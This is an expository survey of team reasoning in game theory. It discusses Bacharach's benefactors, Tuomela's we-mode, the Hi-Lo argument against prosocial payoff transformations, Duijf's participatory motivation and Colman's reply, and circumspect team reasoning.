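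Bacharach called someone a benefactor if she has adopted the team utility as her own goal but still reasons individually. The act utilitarians in Regan's game are benefactors. A benefactor asks what she should do for the group, given what the others will probably do, whereas a team reasoner asks what the group should do. In Dilemma A both of them cooperate if they care about the average payoff, so we can't tell them apart by their behaviour. But in Regan's game a benefactor who expects her partner not to push has no reason to push, while a team reasoner pushes. Bacharach proved that the team's best plan is always an equilibrium among benefactors, but there can be other equilibria too.

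The philosopher Raimo Tuomela drew a similar distinction. In the I-mode, a person thinks and acts as a private individual. She may do so selfishly or to further the group's interests, which Tuomela called the pro-group I-mode. In the we-mode, she thinks and acts as a member of the group. In *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010) argue that this distinction complements Bacharach's theory by supplying concepts, and that Bacharach's mathematical results support the distinction. Tuomela later matched the pro-group I-mode to the benefactor and the we-mode to the team reasoner.

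The distinction also applies to large groups. *Solving Collective Action Problems We-reasoning as Moral Deliberation* contrasts acting for the sake of the group with acting as part of it. The two often lead to the same action when the group needs every member's contribution, since each person can see that the result depends on her. They can lead to different actions in cases such as voting or cutting carbon emissions. One vote rarely changes a result, so someone who cares about the group but asks only what her own vote will achieve may not vote. Someone who asks what the group should do may conclude that its members should vote, and therefore that she should.

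Not everyone thinks that the we-mode is a separate kind of reasoning. *Joint actions we mode and I mode* argues that Tuomela's version cannot be satisfactorily distinguished from the pro-group I-mode, so an individualist account is preferable. *Beyond team-directed reasoning* presents a more limited reduction, in which an important part of we-mode reasoning recommends the same actions as I-mode reasoning with certain preferences. It also describes situations in which pro-group intentions guarantee successful cooperation and team-directed reasoning does not. Because people can reach the same action by different reasoning, the reduction weakens claims about what team reasoning achieves more than claims about how people think.

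### Whose intention is it?

Philosophers of action have tried to distinguish acting together from merely acting side by side. According to Michael Bratman, people share an intention when each intends that they do something together, by way of each other's intentions and with compatible plans. Petersson (2016) argues in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* that people who meet these conditions are benefactors at best. Each person's intention has the form "I intend that we do this", so the intention is about the group, but the person still decides as an individual. In Hi-Lo, two such people could settle on Low without violating any of Bratman's conditions, because each would be fitting her plan to the other's.

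The best reply for Bratman is that he never offered shared intention as a solution to Hi-Lo. People can coordinate in other ways, such as by making promises or following conventions, and sometimes they fail. Petersson largely accepts this. But Bratman also claims that people who violate the norms of a shared intention normally violate norms of individual planning too. Two people who settle on Low are an awkward case for that claim, since they seem collectively irrational although neither is planning badly.

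Petersson's objection is more serious for Tuomela, who did claim that his theory captures the change of agency. Tuomela says that a member has a we-mode intention to carry out a joint action if he intends to do his part, believes that enough others will do theirs, believes that the participants share this belief, and has his intention partly for these reasons. Two players who expect each other to choose Low can meet all these conditions, since each intends to do her part in "both choose Low" and correctly believes that the other will do the same. Petersson finds the same problem in Tuomela's longer definition from 2013, which adds that the members collectively accept the intention as serving the group's interests.

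Tuomela's informal discussion does treat groups as the basic agents in we-mode reasoning, so the fault may be in the definitions rather than the idea. Petersson proposes a repair, using an analogy with speech. Someone who says "It is raining" usually means here and now, but if she has just been on the phone to her family, she may mean at home. The place is part of the viewpoint she speaks from, not part of what she says. Similarly, one person's intention can have the group's viewpoint. My intention to turn a page succeeds only if I turn it, and an intention held from the group's viewpoint succeeds only if the group acts. This explains, without assuming a group mind, how one person could have such an intention, but not what causes her to adopt the group's viewpoint.

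Gold and Sugden similarly argue that the usual analyses count the behaviour in any Nash equilibrium as the result of a collective intention, even when nobody is cooperating. In Dilemma A, for instance, two defectors each intend to defect and expect the other to do so. Gold and Sugden propose that an intention is collective if team reasoning produced it, which excludes defectors who were each looking after themselves.

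### From "we should" to "I should"

A group can act only through its members, so team reasoning needs a step from "we should do this" to "I should do my part". Bacharach thought that logic requires this step, because nobody can coherently will something without willing what she knows it entails. Suppose two people are walking towards each other on a narrow path. If one of them believes that they should both keep left, she must also believe that she should keep left herself.

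This is doubtful as a general rule. Perhaps two hunters should both go for stag, but if one has already run after a rabbit, the other will go hungry by staying at her post. The step is more secure under the four conditions, because each hunter then knows that the other will do his part. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who knows that her partner will cooperate can still get more for herself by defecting. From "we should both cooperate" she can conclude what to do as a member of the pair, but not that cooperating serves her individual goals.

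Gold replies that ordinary decision theory depends on a similar step. A person who decides to save for retirement has to carry out the plan on many separate days, and on each she might prefer to spend the money. If it is rational for her to save today because saving is best for her life as a whole, then the interests of a larger unit can give a reason to the part that acts. This doesn't prove that the step is valid, but a critic who rejects it for groups has to explain why it is acceptable for a person over time.

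### Can a group choose, and why join one?

Some critics think that only individuals can make choices, because groups are made of individuals. A piece in the New Statesman (2020) replies that people are made of cells, but their choices aren't made of their cells' choices. The members of a cricket team can ask what they should do and then do it, and nothing about the relation of parts to wholes prevents this. Other critics object that evolution would favour people who put themselves first. The reply is that natural selection has produced altruistic desires, and could have produced group reasoning in a similar way. Bacharach thought that selection between groups was responsible. He also suggested that selection between individuals might have been enough, because our ancestors faced many kinds of games and team reasoning is a simple method that works well in a variety of them.

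Hofmeyr and Ross worry instead that the word "reasoning" is too narrow, because people often act for a group by reflex, without working out the best combination of actions. They prefer to speak of team agency and treat deliberate team reasoning as one way it comes about. Their view keeps the change of agency, but evidence that people act for a group is then not necessarily evidence that they went through Bacharach's steps.

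Binmore's charge of "a wrong analysis of the wrong game" was that anyone who cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma must have had other payoffs. Gold accepts this for players who see themselves as individual agents, but rejects the assumption that only individuals can be agents. Petersson concedes more to Binmore, arguing that a pair that chooses among all four outcomes as a single agent is no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Team reasoning therefore describes one way people can leave that game, but does not show that cooperation is rational in it. The charge has less force in Hi-Lo, where the theorist can have the payoffs exactly right and still be unable to derive the choice of High.

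A player might accept all of this and still ask why she should think as a member of a team. Susan Hurley answered that a person can recognize, as an individual, that a group she belongs to could bring about outcomes she prefers to any she could achieve alone. Browne's *Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018) argues that this answer leaves a gap between reasons for individuals and reasons for team members, because Hurley does not show that a person must become a team member to gain the advantages of coordination in Hi-Lo.

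The Prisoner's Dilemma makes Hurley's answer even harder to defend. Petersson cites an argument by Elisabeth Pacherie, who imagines players choosing how to reason before they choose how to act. This choice has the same payoffs as the original dilemma. A player who asks "Which question should I ask?" does best to reason individually, whatever her partner does, because team reasoning would lead her to cooperate. If the players ask "Which question should we ask?", the answer is to team reason, but they have already taken the group's viewpoint by asking it.

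The best reply to Browne gives up on proving that rationality requires people to team reason. Gold and Colman point out that instrumental rationality means finding the best means to an agent's ends, so we must specify the agent before we can apply it. Standard game theory assumes that the agent is the individual, and it has no argument for this either. They conclude that if people ought to identify with a group, the reason must come from outside instrumental rationality, most plausibly from morality. Regan's theory relies on morality in this way. His utilitarians already want the most good for everyone and only need to work out whom to act with, but the theory gives people who don't share that goal no reason to join them.

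## The Hi-Lo argument against prosocial payoffs

Hi-Lo is easy for the people who play it, but much of the case for team reasoning depends on it. Many theories can explain why people cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Bacharach thought that the strongest argument for his own explanation was that the same theory also predicts High in Hi-Lo, which he believed payoff transformations could not do. The argument against them has three premises and a conclusion:

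1. High is the rational choice in Hi-Lo, and people make it.
2. Every standard prosocial transformation of the payoffs leaves joint Low an equilibrium.
3. Players who reason only by best replies cannot choose between equilibria.
4. So something other than prosocial payoffs explains the choice of High.

A prosocial transformation here adds concern for the other player's payoff, for equality or for kindness. Team reasoning isn't part of the conclusion, so to infer that people team reason, one must also show that no other explanation of why players choose High is as good.

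### Why concern for others leaves Hi-Lo unchanged

Prosocial payoffs leave joint Low an equilibrium in Hi-Lo. In every cell, both players get the same payoff m, which is 2, 1 or 0. A player who maximizes Edgeworth's x + wy therefore values each outcome at m + wm, or (1 + w)m. Her sympathy multiplies every payoff by the same positive number, so it doesn't affect her choices. However much she cares about her partner, High is better for her only if she thinks he will choose it with a probability above 1/3.

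If the two weights add up to 1, even the numbers stay the same. *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) gives the example of a player who weights her own payoff by 0.6 and her partner's by 0.4. Joint High is still worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2 to her.

Concern for equality makes no difference either. The gap between the players' payoffs is 0 in every cell, so the penalties in Fehr and Schmidt's model are 0 whatever the values of α and β. Van Lange's formula reduces to (w₁ + w₂)m for the same reason. Joint Low remains an equilibrium even if the players' payoffs differ slightly, because a player who switches to High alone lowers both payoffs by one point.

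### Three impossibility theorems

In 2021 the philosopher Hein Duijf generalized this proof to classes of payoff transformation. To stop joint Low from being an equilibrium, a transformation must make at least one player want to switch to High while her partner stays with Low. She would have to prefer both players getting 0 to both getting 1. Duijf identified three conditions that exclude such a preference.

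Duijf calls a player's motivation equity-Pareto if, between two outcomes that each pay everyone equally, she prefers one exactly when it gives everyone more. Every outcome in Hi-Lo gives both players the same payoff, so two such players prefer 1 each to 0 each, which makes joint Low an equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt's model meets this condition. So does any theory in which people accept a lower payoff only to reduce inequality, because the condition doesn't restrict how they rank unequal outcomes.

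**Social value orientation.** The second theorem covers players who maximize any weighted sum of the two payoffs, with or without Fehr and Schmidt's penalties. If joint High is an equilibrium for such players, so is joint Low. Both players receive the same payoff m in every outcome of Hi-Lo, so each values an outcome at (w₁ + w₂)m. High is a best reply to High only if w₁ + w₂ is at least 0, since a player with a negative sum would prefer a payoff of 0 to one of 2. Low is then also a best reply to Low. The theorem has to assume that joint High is an equilibrium because the weights can be negative. If each player's weights add up to less than 0, both want to miscoordinate, so neither joint High nor joint Low is an equilibrium.

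**Reciprocity.** Rabin's measure of a player's kindness holds her partner's action fixed. At joint Low, it therefore includes only alternatives in which one player switches and the other still chooses Low. This excludes joint High, which would be better for both.

Duijf's condition for this case is partial-conformity-Pareto. It applies to an outcome that gives every player at least as much as any other outcome in which at least one player acts the same way. It requires that no player value any of those other outcomes more highly. Joint Low is such an outcome, because it gives each player 1, and a switch by either player alone gives both 0. Neither player has treated the other unkindly, and neither can help the other by switching alone, so joint Low is again an equilibrium.

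Reciprocity can also add an equilibrium that is worse than joint Low. Suppose we divide the payoffs in Hi-Lo by 4, so that joint High pays each player 0.5 and joint Low pays each 0.25. If one player chooses High and the other Low, Rabin's definition gives both a kindness of −1, since each could have helped the other by matching. At these stakes, each would rather hurt an unkind partner than earn the extra money, so miscoordination is an equilibrium.

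The theorems don't cover every payoff transformation. Duijf himself later constructed one that rules out Low by letting players care about which group actions they take part in.

### When everyone shares the team's goal

A benefactor, the most prosocial player imaginable, shares the team's goal but still reasons individually. Bacharach (1999) argued that team reasoning requires more than sharing the goal. He showed that every optimal team plan is an equilibrium among benefactors, but that benefactors can also be in equilibrium on a plan that is not optimal for the team.

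An optimal plan is an equilibrium. Let U be the team utility, and suppose that no combination of actions has a higher U than plan A. If one benefactor departs from A while the others keep to it, the resulting combination can't have a higher U than A. She cares only about U, so she gains nothing by departing.

The converse fails for the same reason that Regan's two act utilitarians can both leave the button alone. At joint Low in Hi-Lo, U is 1, and a player who switches alone reduces it to 0. Joint High would raise U to 2, but both players would have to switch together.

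Economists knew of a similar gap from Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's theory of teams. A team in their sense is a set of people who share one goal but have different information, such as salespeople who each know only their own customers. *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* places this theory between the theory of individual decisions under uncertainty and game theory. Team theorists look for the best decision rules, which specify what each member should do given what he or she knows.

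A set of rules is team-optimal if no other set gives the team a higher expected payoff. It is person-by-person optimal if no member can raise the team's expected payoff by changing only their own rule. Hi-Lo is a simple team problem in which nobody has private information. Everyone choosing High is team-optimal, while everyone choosing Low is only person-by-person optimal.

The two kinds of optimality coincide if the team's payoff is a smooth and concave function of the members' decisions, roughly the shape of a single rounded hill. Someone on such a hill who can't get higher by moving north, south, east or west must be at the top. Hi-Lo's payoff has a different shape. If both players choose High with probability t, each expects a payoff of 2t² + (1 − t)². This is 1 when t is 0, falls to 2/3 when t is 1/3, and rises to 2 when t is 1, so two players who moved gradually from Low to High would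 at first lower their expected payoffs.

In a firm, a manager can solve this coordination problem by acting as the director in Bacharach's model. Two strangers playing Hi-Lo have no manager, and prosocial payoffs give them the right goal but do not determine which option each should choose.

### Where the argument applies

The Hi-Lo argument has no force in games where prosocial payoffs leave cooperation as the only equilibrium. Colman and colleagues apply the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1:

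| Weighted dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 2.2, 2.8 |
| Defect | 2.8, 2.2 | 2, 2 |

Cooperation is now dominant, even though the same weights changed nothing in Hi-Lo. It is also dominant in Dilemma A if the players add up their payoffs. Team reasoners who care about the pair's total cooperate in these games too, so we can't infer from the choice alone which model is right. Bacharach points out that one theory explains both Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma. That is a reason to prefer the simpler explanation, but people might still cooperate in dilemmas out of concern for others and choose High for a different reason.

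In Dilemma B, adding up the payoffs leaves two equilibria, so the problem from Hi-Lo returns. Gold and Colman make the same point about the Stag Hunt, which payoff transformation can at best turn into a Hi-Lo game. With individual payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, if both hunters care about their combined payoff, hunting stag together is worth 8, hunting rabbit together is worth 6, and hunting different animals is worth 3. Subtracting 3 from each value gives 5, 3 and 0, which is a Hi-Lo game.

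Prosocial payoffs still make cooperation easier in both games. A hunter who cares about the total should hunt stag if she thinks her partner is more than 3/8 likely to do so, compared with 3/4 if she cares only about her own meat. In Dilemma B, a selfish player defects whatever she expects, but one who cares about the total cooperates if she thinks her partner is more than 1/3 likely to cooperate. Prosocial people who are moderately optimistic about each other will therefore often cooperate without team reasoning, although their social preferences do not explain why they are optimistic.

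### Do people choose High, and is it rational?

Strong evidence shows that people choose High in Hi-Lo itself. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) reports that they do so even when the two actions have neutral labels.

People are less predictable in other coordination games. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* describes a two-action game in which one of the two equilibria was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet only half of the participants chose the action that belonged to it. *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction* (Colman, 2003) also cites mixed results from tests of payoff dominance. So it would be a mistake to conclude from Hi-Lo that people always aim for the payoff-dominant equilibrium. These results are less of a problem for the claim about Hi-Lo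 itself, because players who fail to match in that game get 0 whichever action they chose.

A standard game theorist can say that rationality permits both actions and that people choose High for some other reason. Gold and Sugden concede that most plausible theories of imperfect rationality predict High, because without informative labels the two actions differ only in their payoffs. But they find it unsatisfactory to appeal to imperfect rationality in such a simple game. This is a judgement about what a theory of rationality should achieve, and someone who doesn't share it can look for a psychological explanation of the behaviour, such as level-k reasoning, in which each player assumes that others reason less deeply than she does.

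Bacharach counted a way of reasoning as valid in games if it tends to produce success, measured by the payoffs. Team reasoning meets this standard because it leads both players to High, while best-reply reasoning leaves them undecided. But this standard is based only on results, and animals can get good results without reasoning about what the group should do. Colman and colleagues point out that honeybee scouts face a Hi-Lo game when they have found nest sites of different quality. Their dances indicate each site's location and quality, and the swarm settles on the better one. Unlike the players in the experiments, the bees can signal to each other, but the example still shows that reaching the better equilibrium is weak evidence of the process that led to it.

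### Can an individual reason her way to High?

Several arguments try to derive High from individual reasoning alone, which would refute the claim that best-reply reasoning can't choose between equilibria.

A player who has no idea what her partner will do might treat his two actions as equally likely. High then yields 1 on average and Low yields 1/2, so she chooses High. Gold and Colman object that if this reasoning were sound, her partner could foresee her choice and would choose High for certain, which contradicts her assumption that his two actions are equally likely. Colman and colleagues show that starting from a probability of 0.75 leads to the same contradiction.

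This objection shows only that the players can't deduce High from common knowledge of their rationality in this way. People may still reason like this, and may do well when they do. A player who starts from equal odds and then works out what her partner will do becomes more confident that he will choose High, and High is still her best choice.

Another argument compares the best and worst that can happen. High offers a best case of 2 and Low a best case of 1, while the worst case is 0 for both, so High looks like the better bet. Colman tests this rule on a modified game:

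| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Low is now dominant for the column player. The row player can foresee that he will choose it, so she should choose Low too. But the rule still favours High, because she can get 6 from High and only 3 from Low. Team reasoning also favours High here if the pair wants the largest total, but a team reasoner relies on her partner to identify with the pair, whereas the rule uses no information about him.

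A more promising idea is that joint High stands out. Thomas Schelling found that people are good at coordinating on conspicuous options, or focal points. In his informal experiments, 86 per cent of people chose heads when they had to match someone else's choice of heads or tails. At that rate, two people would match about three quarters of the time, compared with half if they chose at random.

Colman uses an argument by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert to explain why a rational player still has no reason to choose High just because joint High stands out. Its standing out gives the player a reason only if she expects her partner to act on it, and he has a reason to act on it only if he expects her to do so. The reasoning is circular again, even if they have agreed in advance that joint High stands out. Gilbert's argument is about reasons, though, and people may well choose High because it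 stands out to them.

### Payoff dominance as an extra principle

In their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection, Harsanyi and Selten avoided the circular reasoning by adding to the standard assumptions the principle that rational players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever there is one. Risk dominance is a secondary criterion. The principle selects joint High in Hi-Lo and joint stag in the Stag Hunt. But as Gold and Colman explain, it does not explain why rational players would choose these outcomes, and Harsanyi and Selten regarded it as a temporary workaround.

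Harsanyi later abandoned payoff dominance because of Aumann's argument that an agreement to hunt stag may be worthless. That may be a good reason to drop it as a general principle, but not to reject its use in Hi-Lo, where a player who plans to choose Low wants her partner to choose Low too, so she has no reason to promise High.

Hollis and Sugden's objection in *Rationality in action* (1993) does apply to Hi-Lo. They argue that preferring an outcome that is better for everyone is a principle of rationality only for players who see themselves as a team. Payoff dominance compares joint High with joint Low, but a player on her own can't choose between those. If the players ask what they should do as a pair, both are options, and they need no extra principle to pick the better one.

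This is particularly awkward for orthodox game theorists. Binmore, as quoted by Colman, described the strict school as deriving its prescriptions from individual rationality "without the need to invent collective rationality criteria". If Hollis and Sugden are right, payoff dominance is a collective rationality criterion.

A theorist outside that school could accept payoff dominance as a basic principle of rational play between individuals. Combined with prosocial payoffs, this principle would reproduce the choices of team reasoners in all these games. Suppose the players are benefactors with the same team utility, and exactly one plan maximizes it. That plan is an equilibrium by Bacharach's result, and it is payoff-dominant because every player values it more than any other outcome. Benefactors who follow the principle therefore choose High in Hi-Lo, and if they care about the total payoff,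 they hunt stag and cooperate in both dilemmas. The Hi-Lo argument succeeds against prosocial payoffs combined with best-reply reasoning alone. To defeat prosocial payoffs combined with payoff dominance, its defenders also need Hollis and Sugden's claim that anyone who follows the payoff-dominance principle is already thinking as a member of a team.

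## Whether some payoff transformation can reproduce team reasoning

The impossibility theorems rule out explanations of High that rely on sympathy, equality or kindness, but people may care about other things. In *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning* (2021), Duijf follows those theorems with a payoff transformation that does select High. Under this transformation, players care about which group actions they take part in, but each still reasons as an individual. Duijf concludes that team reasoning can be viewed as a payoff transformation, which Colman disputes.

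### Participatory motivation

Duijf took the idea from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who argued that people who act together often intend to contribute to a collective outcome. Someone with a participatory motivation will give up some of her own material payoff to do her part in the group's best plan, and she does so more readily when it costs her less. Her utility is:

u = γ × (her material payoff) + δ × (the best team utility still compatible with her own action)

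Neither weight can be negative. To find the second term, she considers everything her partner might do alongside her action and takes the combination that is best for the team, whether or not he actually does his part. (Some learning rules for artificial agents use the same maximum.)

In Hi-Lo, the team utility is 2 for joint High, 1 for joint Low and 0 otherwise. The best result compatible with either choice is that both players make it, so choosing High adds 2δ and choosing Low adds δ.

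| Participatory Hi-Lo | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2γ + 2δ, 2γ + 2δ | 2δ, δ |
| Low | δ, 2δ | γ + δ, γ + δ |

At joint Low each player has γ + δ, and a player who switches alone gets 2δ, so joint Low stops being an equilibrium exactly when δ is greater than γ. High is then dominant, since it is also the better reply to High. If δ is less than γ, High is better when the player thinks her partner will choose it with a probability above (1 − δ/γ)/3. This threshold falls from 1/3 when δ is 0, as for a selfish player, to 1/6 when δ is half of γ.

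The motive escapes the impossibility theorems because a player with δ above γ prefers choosing High against Low to joint Low, even though the former pays both players 0 and the latter 1. She also distinguishes between two outcomes that pay everyone 0, because she sees choosing High against Low as doing her part in joint High, and choosing Low against High as doing her part in joint Low. Standard decision theory attaches utilities to outcomes regardless of how they came about, but Duijf points out that economists had already dropped this assumption in models such as Rabin's.

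Participatory motives can also produce cooperation in both dilemmas. Let the team utility be the pair's total payoff. In Dilemma A, cooperating adds 6δ and defecting adds 5δ, so a player cooperates with a cooperator if δ is above 2γ and with a defector if δ is above γ. In Dilemma B, cooperating adds 6δ and defecting adds 4δ, and the corresponding thresholds are γ/2 and 2γ. Cooperation is dominant in both games once δ is above 2γ. In Dilemma B, this removes mutual defection as an equilibrium, which adding up the payoffs could not do.

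Duijf's general theorem covers games in which all the players belong to one team and exactly one plan maximizes the team utility. If the players care only about participation, so that γ is 0 and δ is positive, the best plan is the only Nash equilibrium. This is because a player's part in the best plan allows the highest team utility, while any other action rules that plan out, so the best result it allows is lower. Her part is therefore better for her than any other action, whatever the others do.

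The formula can fail to reproduce team reasoning when there is no unique best plan. In Karpus and Gold's matching game, three indistinguishable options are worth 10 each and a fourth is worth 9. A purely participatory player values the first three at 10δ each and the fourth at 9δ, so she picks one of the three and usually fails to match. Team reasoners who consider only plans they can carry out choose the fourth. A theorist could get the same answer by applying the formula only to those plans, but would first have to work out, as team reasoners do, which plans the pair can carry out.

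### Copying any prediction

Colman replied to Duijf in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation*, published online in 2022 and in print in 2024. He accepts the proofs but argues that they show very little, because a payoff transformation can copy any theory that predicts a combination of actions. The theorist gives every player a utility of 1 if everyone follows the prediction and 0 otherwise. This works however silly the theory is. If it predicts that everyone chooses Low in Hi-Lo, the method produces utilities that favour Low.

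Applied to the prediction that both players choose High, the method gives:

| Colman's copy | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Colman mistakenly calls joint High the unique Nash equilibrium of this game. Joint Low is also an equilibrium, because both players get 0 there and a player who switches alone still gets 0. High is only weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than Low and is better if the partner chooses High. With more than two players, every combination in which at least two depart from the prediction is an equilibrium, because no player can restore the predicted combination alone.

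The mistake matters because prosocial payoffs were criticized for leaving joint Low as an equilibrium, and Colman's copy does the same. The copy still makes High much easier to choose. A player has reason to choose High if she thinks there is any chance that her partner will, whereas a prosocial player in the original game must think that chance is greater than 1/3.

The repair is to reward each player for her own part alone, with a utility of 1 if she does what the theory predicts for her and 0 if she does not:

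| Repaired copy | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Low | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

High is now better whatever the partner does, so joint High is the only equilibrium. The repair works for any predicted combination in any game, so Colman's general point still holds.

The repaired copy is also very close to Duijf's model. If γ is 0 and δ is 1, High is worth 2 and Low is worth 1 to a participatory player, whatever her partner does. Subtracting 1 from every entry gives the repaired table. However, the copying method can only be used if the theory's prediction is already known. Duijf's formula derives the prediction from the team utility, so it can be applied to new games.

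Colman replies that the formula makes its prediction by maximizing exactly what team reasoners maximize, so it reconstructs their answer indirectly. Duijf partly anticipates this objection by leaving open whether his model excludes collective reasoning, since players may need team reasoning to calculate the team utilities. Whether they need it probably depends on the team utility. Anyone can add up two sums of money without thinking as a member of a team, but an outsider may not be able to work out what a group with more complicated aims is trying to achieve.

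### Would anyone think like that?

Colman also finds the motive psychologically odd, because it is unclear why a player who expects her partner to choose High would value Low as if they had both chosen Low.

*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) discusses a similar motive that economists call Kantian. A Kantian player values each action by what she would get if everyone did the same. In Hi-Lo this makes High worth 2 and Low worth 1 whatever her partner chooses, as in Duijf's model with γ at 0 and δ at 1. The philosopher Jon Elster has argued that this is magical thinking, because one player's choice does not cause the others to follow. But Istrate cites experiments in which people often judge the morality of an action by imagining that everyone did it. This makes Duijf's motive less strange than Colman suggests, although people may not choose actions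 the way they judge them. The Kantian rule is narrower than Duijf's, since it covers only plans in which everyone acts alike.

### Agency and utility

Colman has two further objections. One is that the unit of agency hasn't changed, because each of Duijf's players asks only "What should I do?" Colman argues that an argument about what I should do can't be equivalent to one about what we should do.

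That is a good reason to deny that participatory motivation *is* team reasoning, but Duijf's theorem is about choices. He writes that he does not want to reduce either theory to the other, and that team reasoning theorists who think their theory is irreducible need to look beyond behaviour. Both sides therefore accept that a payoff transformation can match the choices of team reasoners, and they disagree mainly about how much that explains.

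The other objection is that if the payoffs in Hi-Lo are already utilities, they include any wish to take part in a plan, so there is nothing left to transform. A theorist who changes them has solved a different game. Binmore makes a similar complaint about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here the objection comes from a defender of team reasoning.

The objection succeeds if the puzzle is why High is rational for players whose utilities are 2, 1 and 0. It is weaker if the aim is to explain behavior in experiments, where, as Colman acknowledges, the payoffs are usually money and the participants' utilities are unknown. High is the dominant action for a participant with a strong enough participatory motive, so she never faces the circular reasoning in Hi-Lo.

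According to Colman, team reasoning theorists never meant that no conceivable payoff transformation could select High, though their earlier statements were not always so careful. In *Love is not enough*, Colman (2007) claimed that payoff dominance "can be adequately modeled only by departing radically from standard assumptions" about either the unit of agency or the nature of rationality, although "adequately" leaves some room for the later position. After Duijf's result, the defensible claim is that no payoff transformation explains High *credibly* without borrowing from team reasoning, which is harder to prove than an impossibility theorem.

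### Van Lange's transformation

The dispute goes back at least to 2003, when Van Lange and Marcello Gallucci suggested that a transformation analysis could explain why people coordinate well in Hi-Lo. Colman answered that they had misunderstood the problem. The dispute resumed in 2008, after Colman and colleagues presented two experiments as evidence for team reasoning. In *Collective rationality*, Van Lange (2008) agreed that people tend to reason from a team's perspective, asking what they want as a group and what each should do to help achieve it. He argued that this is consistent with his model of social value orientation, and that the model fits the experimental findings.

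Van Lange describes the question a benefactor asks. His model can represent a benefactor's goal, but joint Low is still an equilibrium in Hi-Lo with the transformed payoffs.

In *Team reasoning and collective rationality*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) replied that standard transformations can explain their findings only if players always reason nonstrategically, ignoring what others are likely to do. In Hi-Lo, a prosocial player who treats her partner's actions as equally likely chooses High, but so does a completely selfish player who reasons this way. Ignoring the partner's reasoning therefore explains the choice, and concern for his payoff adds nothing to the explanation.

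### What could separate the models

If utilities may depend on a player's own part in a plan, we can't tell from her choice in a single game whether she changed her payoffs or her unit of agency. Duijf notes that any payoff transformation can also be written as team reasoning by teams of one, though he calls this a conceptual stretch. The difference is therefore primarily psychological. It leads to different predictions about behaviour only if theorists specify the utilities before they see the choices.

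Simplicity is probably not enough to choose between Duijf's model and team reasoning. Duijf's model keeps the standard rule that individuals maximize their own utility, and it lets people trade off participation against material gain. But it needs the same team utility and the same comparison of plans as team reasoning. Duijf would also have to explain when δ is large, just as team reasoning theorists must explain when people identify with a group.

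Behaviour across several games is more informative, as long as the theorist can't choose new weights for each game. Suppose γ is 1 and δ is 2, and a Hi-Lo player learns before choosing that her partner has chosen Low. In the participatory matrix, High is worth 4 to her and Low is worth 3, so she would choose High and both would get nothing. A team reasoner would choose Low, because that gives the pair the best outcome still available.

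Duijf could recalculate the participation term using only the combinations that are still possible. High would then be worth 0 and Low 3, so the player would choose Low. But the value she attaches to choosing High against Low would have fallen from 4 to 0 only because she learned something. The formula therefore looks more like a summary of what a team reasoner would do in each situation than a description of stable preferences.

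Some games can't be used to distinguish payoff transformation from team reasoning. *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory* criticizes the first of the 2008 experiments for using decomposable games, in which each action adds fixed amounts to the two players' payoffs regardless of what the partner does. For example, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 2. A player who wants the largest total therefore cooperates without having to predict her partner's choice, just as a team reasoner would.

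Evidence about mental processes could be more informative, but it is easy to misread. *Testing team reasoning* links group identification to success in coordination games, as team reasoning theorists would expect. A defender of participatory motivation could reply that identifying with a group increases δ.

Evidence about beliefs may be more useful. Duijf cites Sugden's example of an investor who can send money that grows fivefold and a trustee who can return a share. If both know that the trustee will return enough to make sending profitable, the investor isn't being kind by sending, so a trustee who only reciprocates kindness has no reason to return anything. A theory of reciprocity may therefore match what the players do but conflict with what they believe. Team reasoning and participatory motivation also make different assumptions about beliefs. In Hi-Lo, a player with δ above γ chooses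 High whatever she believes about her partner, but a team reasoner needs some assurance that her partner identifies with the pair. An experimenter could vary that assurance without changing the payoffs. If this affected how often people chose High, Duijf's model could explain the result only by letting δ depend on what players believe about each other.

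## Circumspect team reasoning when partners may not reason as a team

Team reasoning as described so far requires common knowledge that everyone identifies with the group, which strangers playing a game once rarely have. Bacharach therefore developed a version in which each member knows only how likely the others are to identify with the group. He called this situation an unreliable team interaction in 1999, and in his book he called the reasoning suited to it circumspect team reasoning.

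### Planning for partners who may not take part

In Bacharach's model, each player has an independent probability ω of identifying with the group. Players who don't identify reason individually, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma they defect. A team plan assigns an action to every member, but only those who identify carry it out. A circumspect team reasoner finds the plan with the highest expected team utility, allowing for the chance that some members won't follow it, and does her part in that plan. If ω is 1, this is ordinary team reasoning.

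Those who identify must agree on the value of ω. Bacharach thought that someone who comes to see a game as a problem "for us" also gets some sense of how likely others are to see it that way. Gold and Sugden compare this shared knowledge to an underground organization whose members have all taken the same oath but know few of the others. A member can't tell whether a stranger belongs, but if he does, she knows what he has sworn to do.

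In restricted team reasoning, members know exactly who won't take part, and they choose the best plan for the rest. Regan's advice to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating has this form. If three people have agreed to move a piano and the other two know that one has gone home, they can plan around his absence. Circumspect reasoners must choose a plan without knowing whether anyone has gone home. Gold (2014) reports in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* that Bacharach preferred the circumspect version because people often don't know who will identify with the group or what the others will do.

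Pacuit and Roy (2010) formalize the model in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency* by treating each individual as a team of one. Each player ends up acting either for the pair or for herself. The plans are in equilibrium if no team, including the teams of one, can raise its expected utility by changing its own plan.

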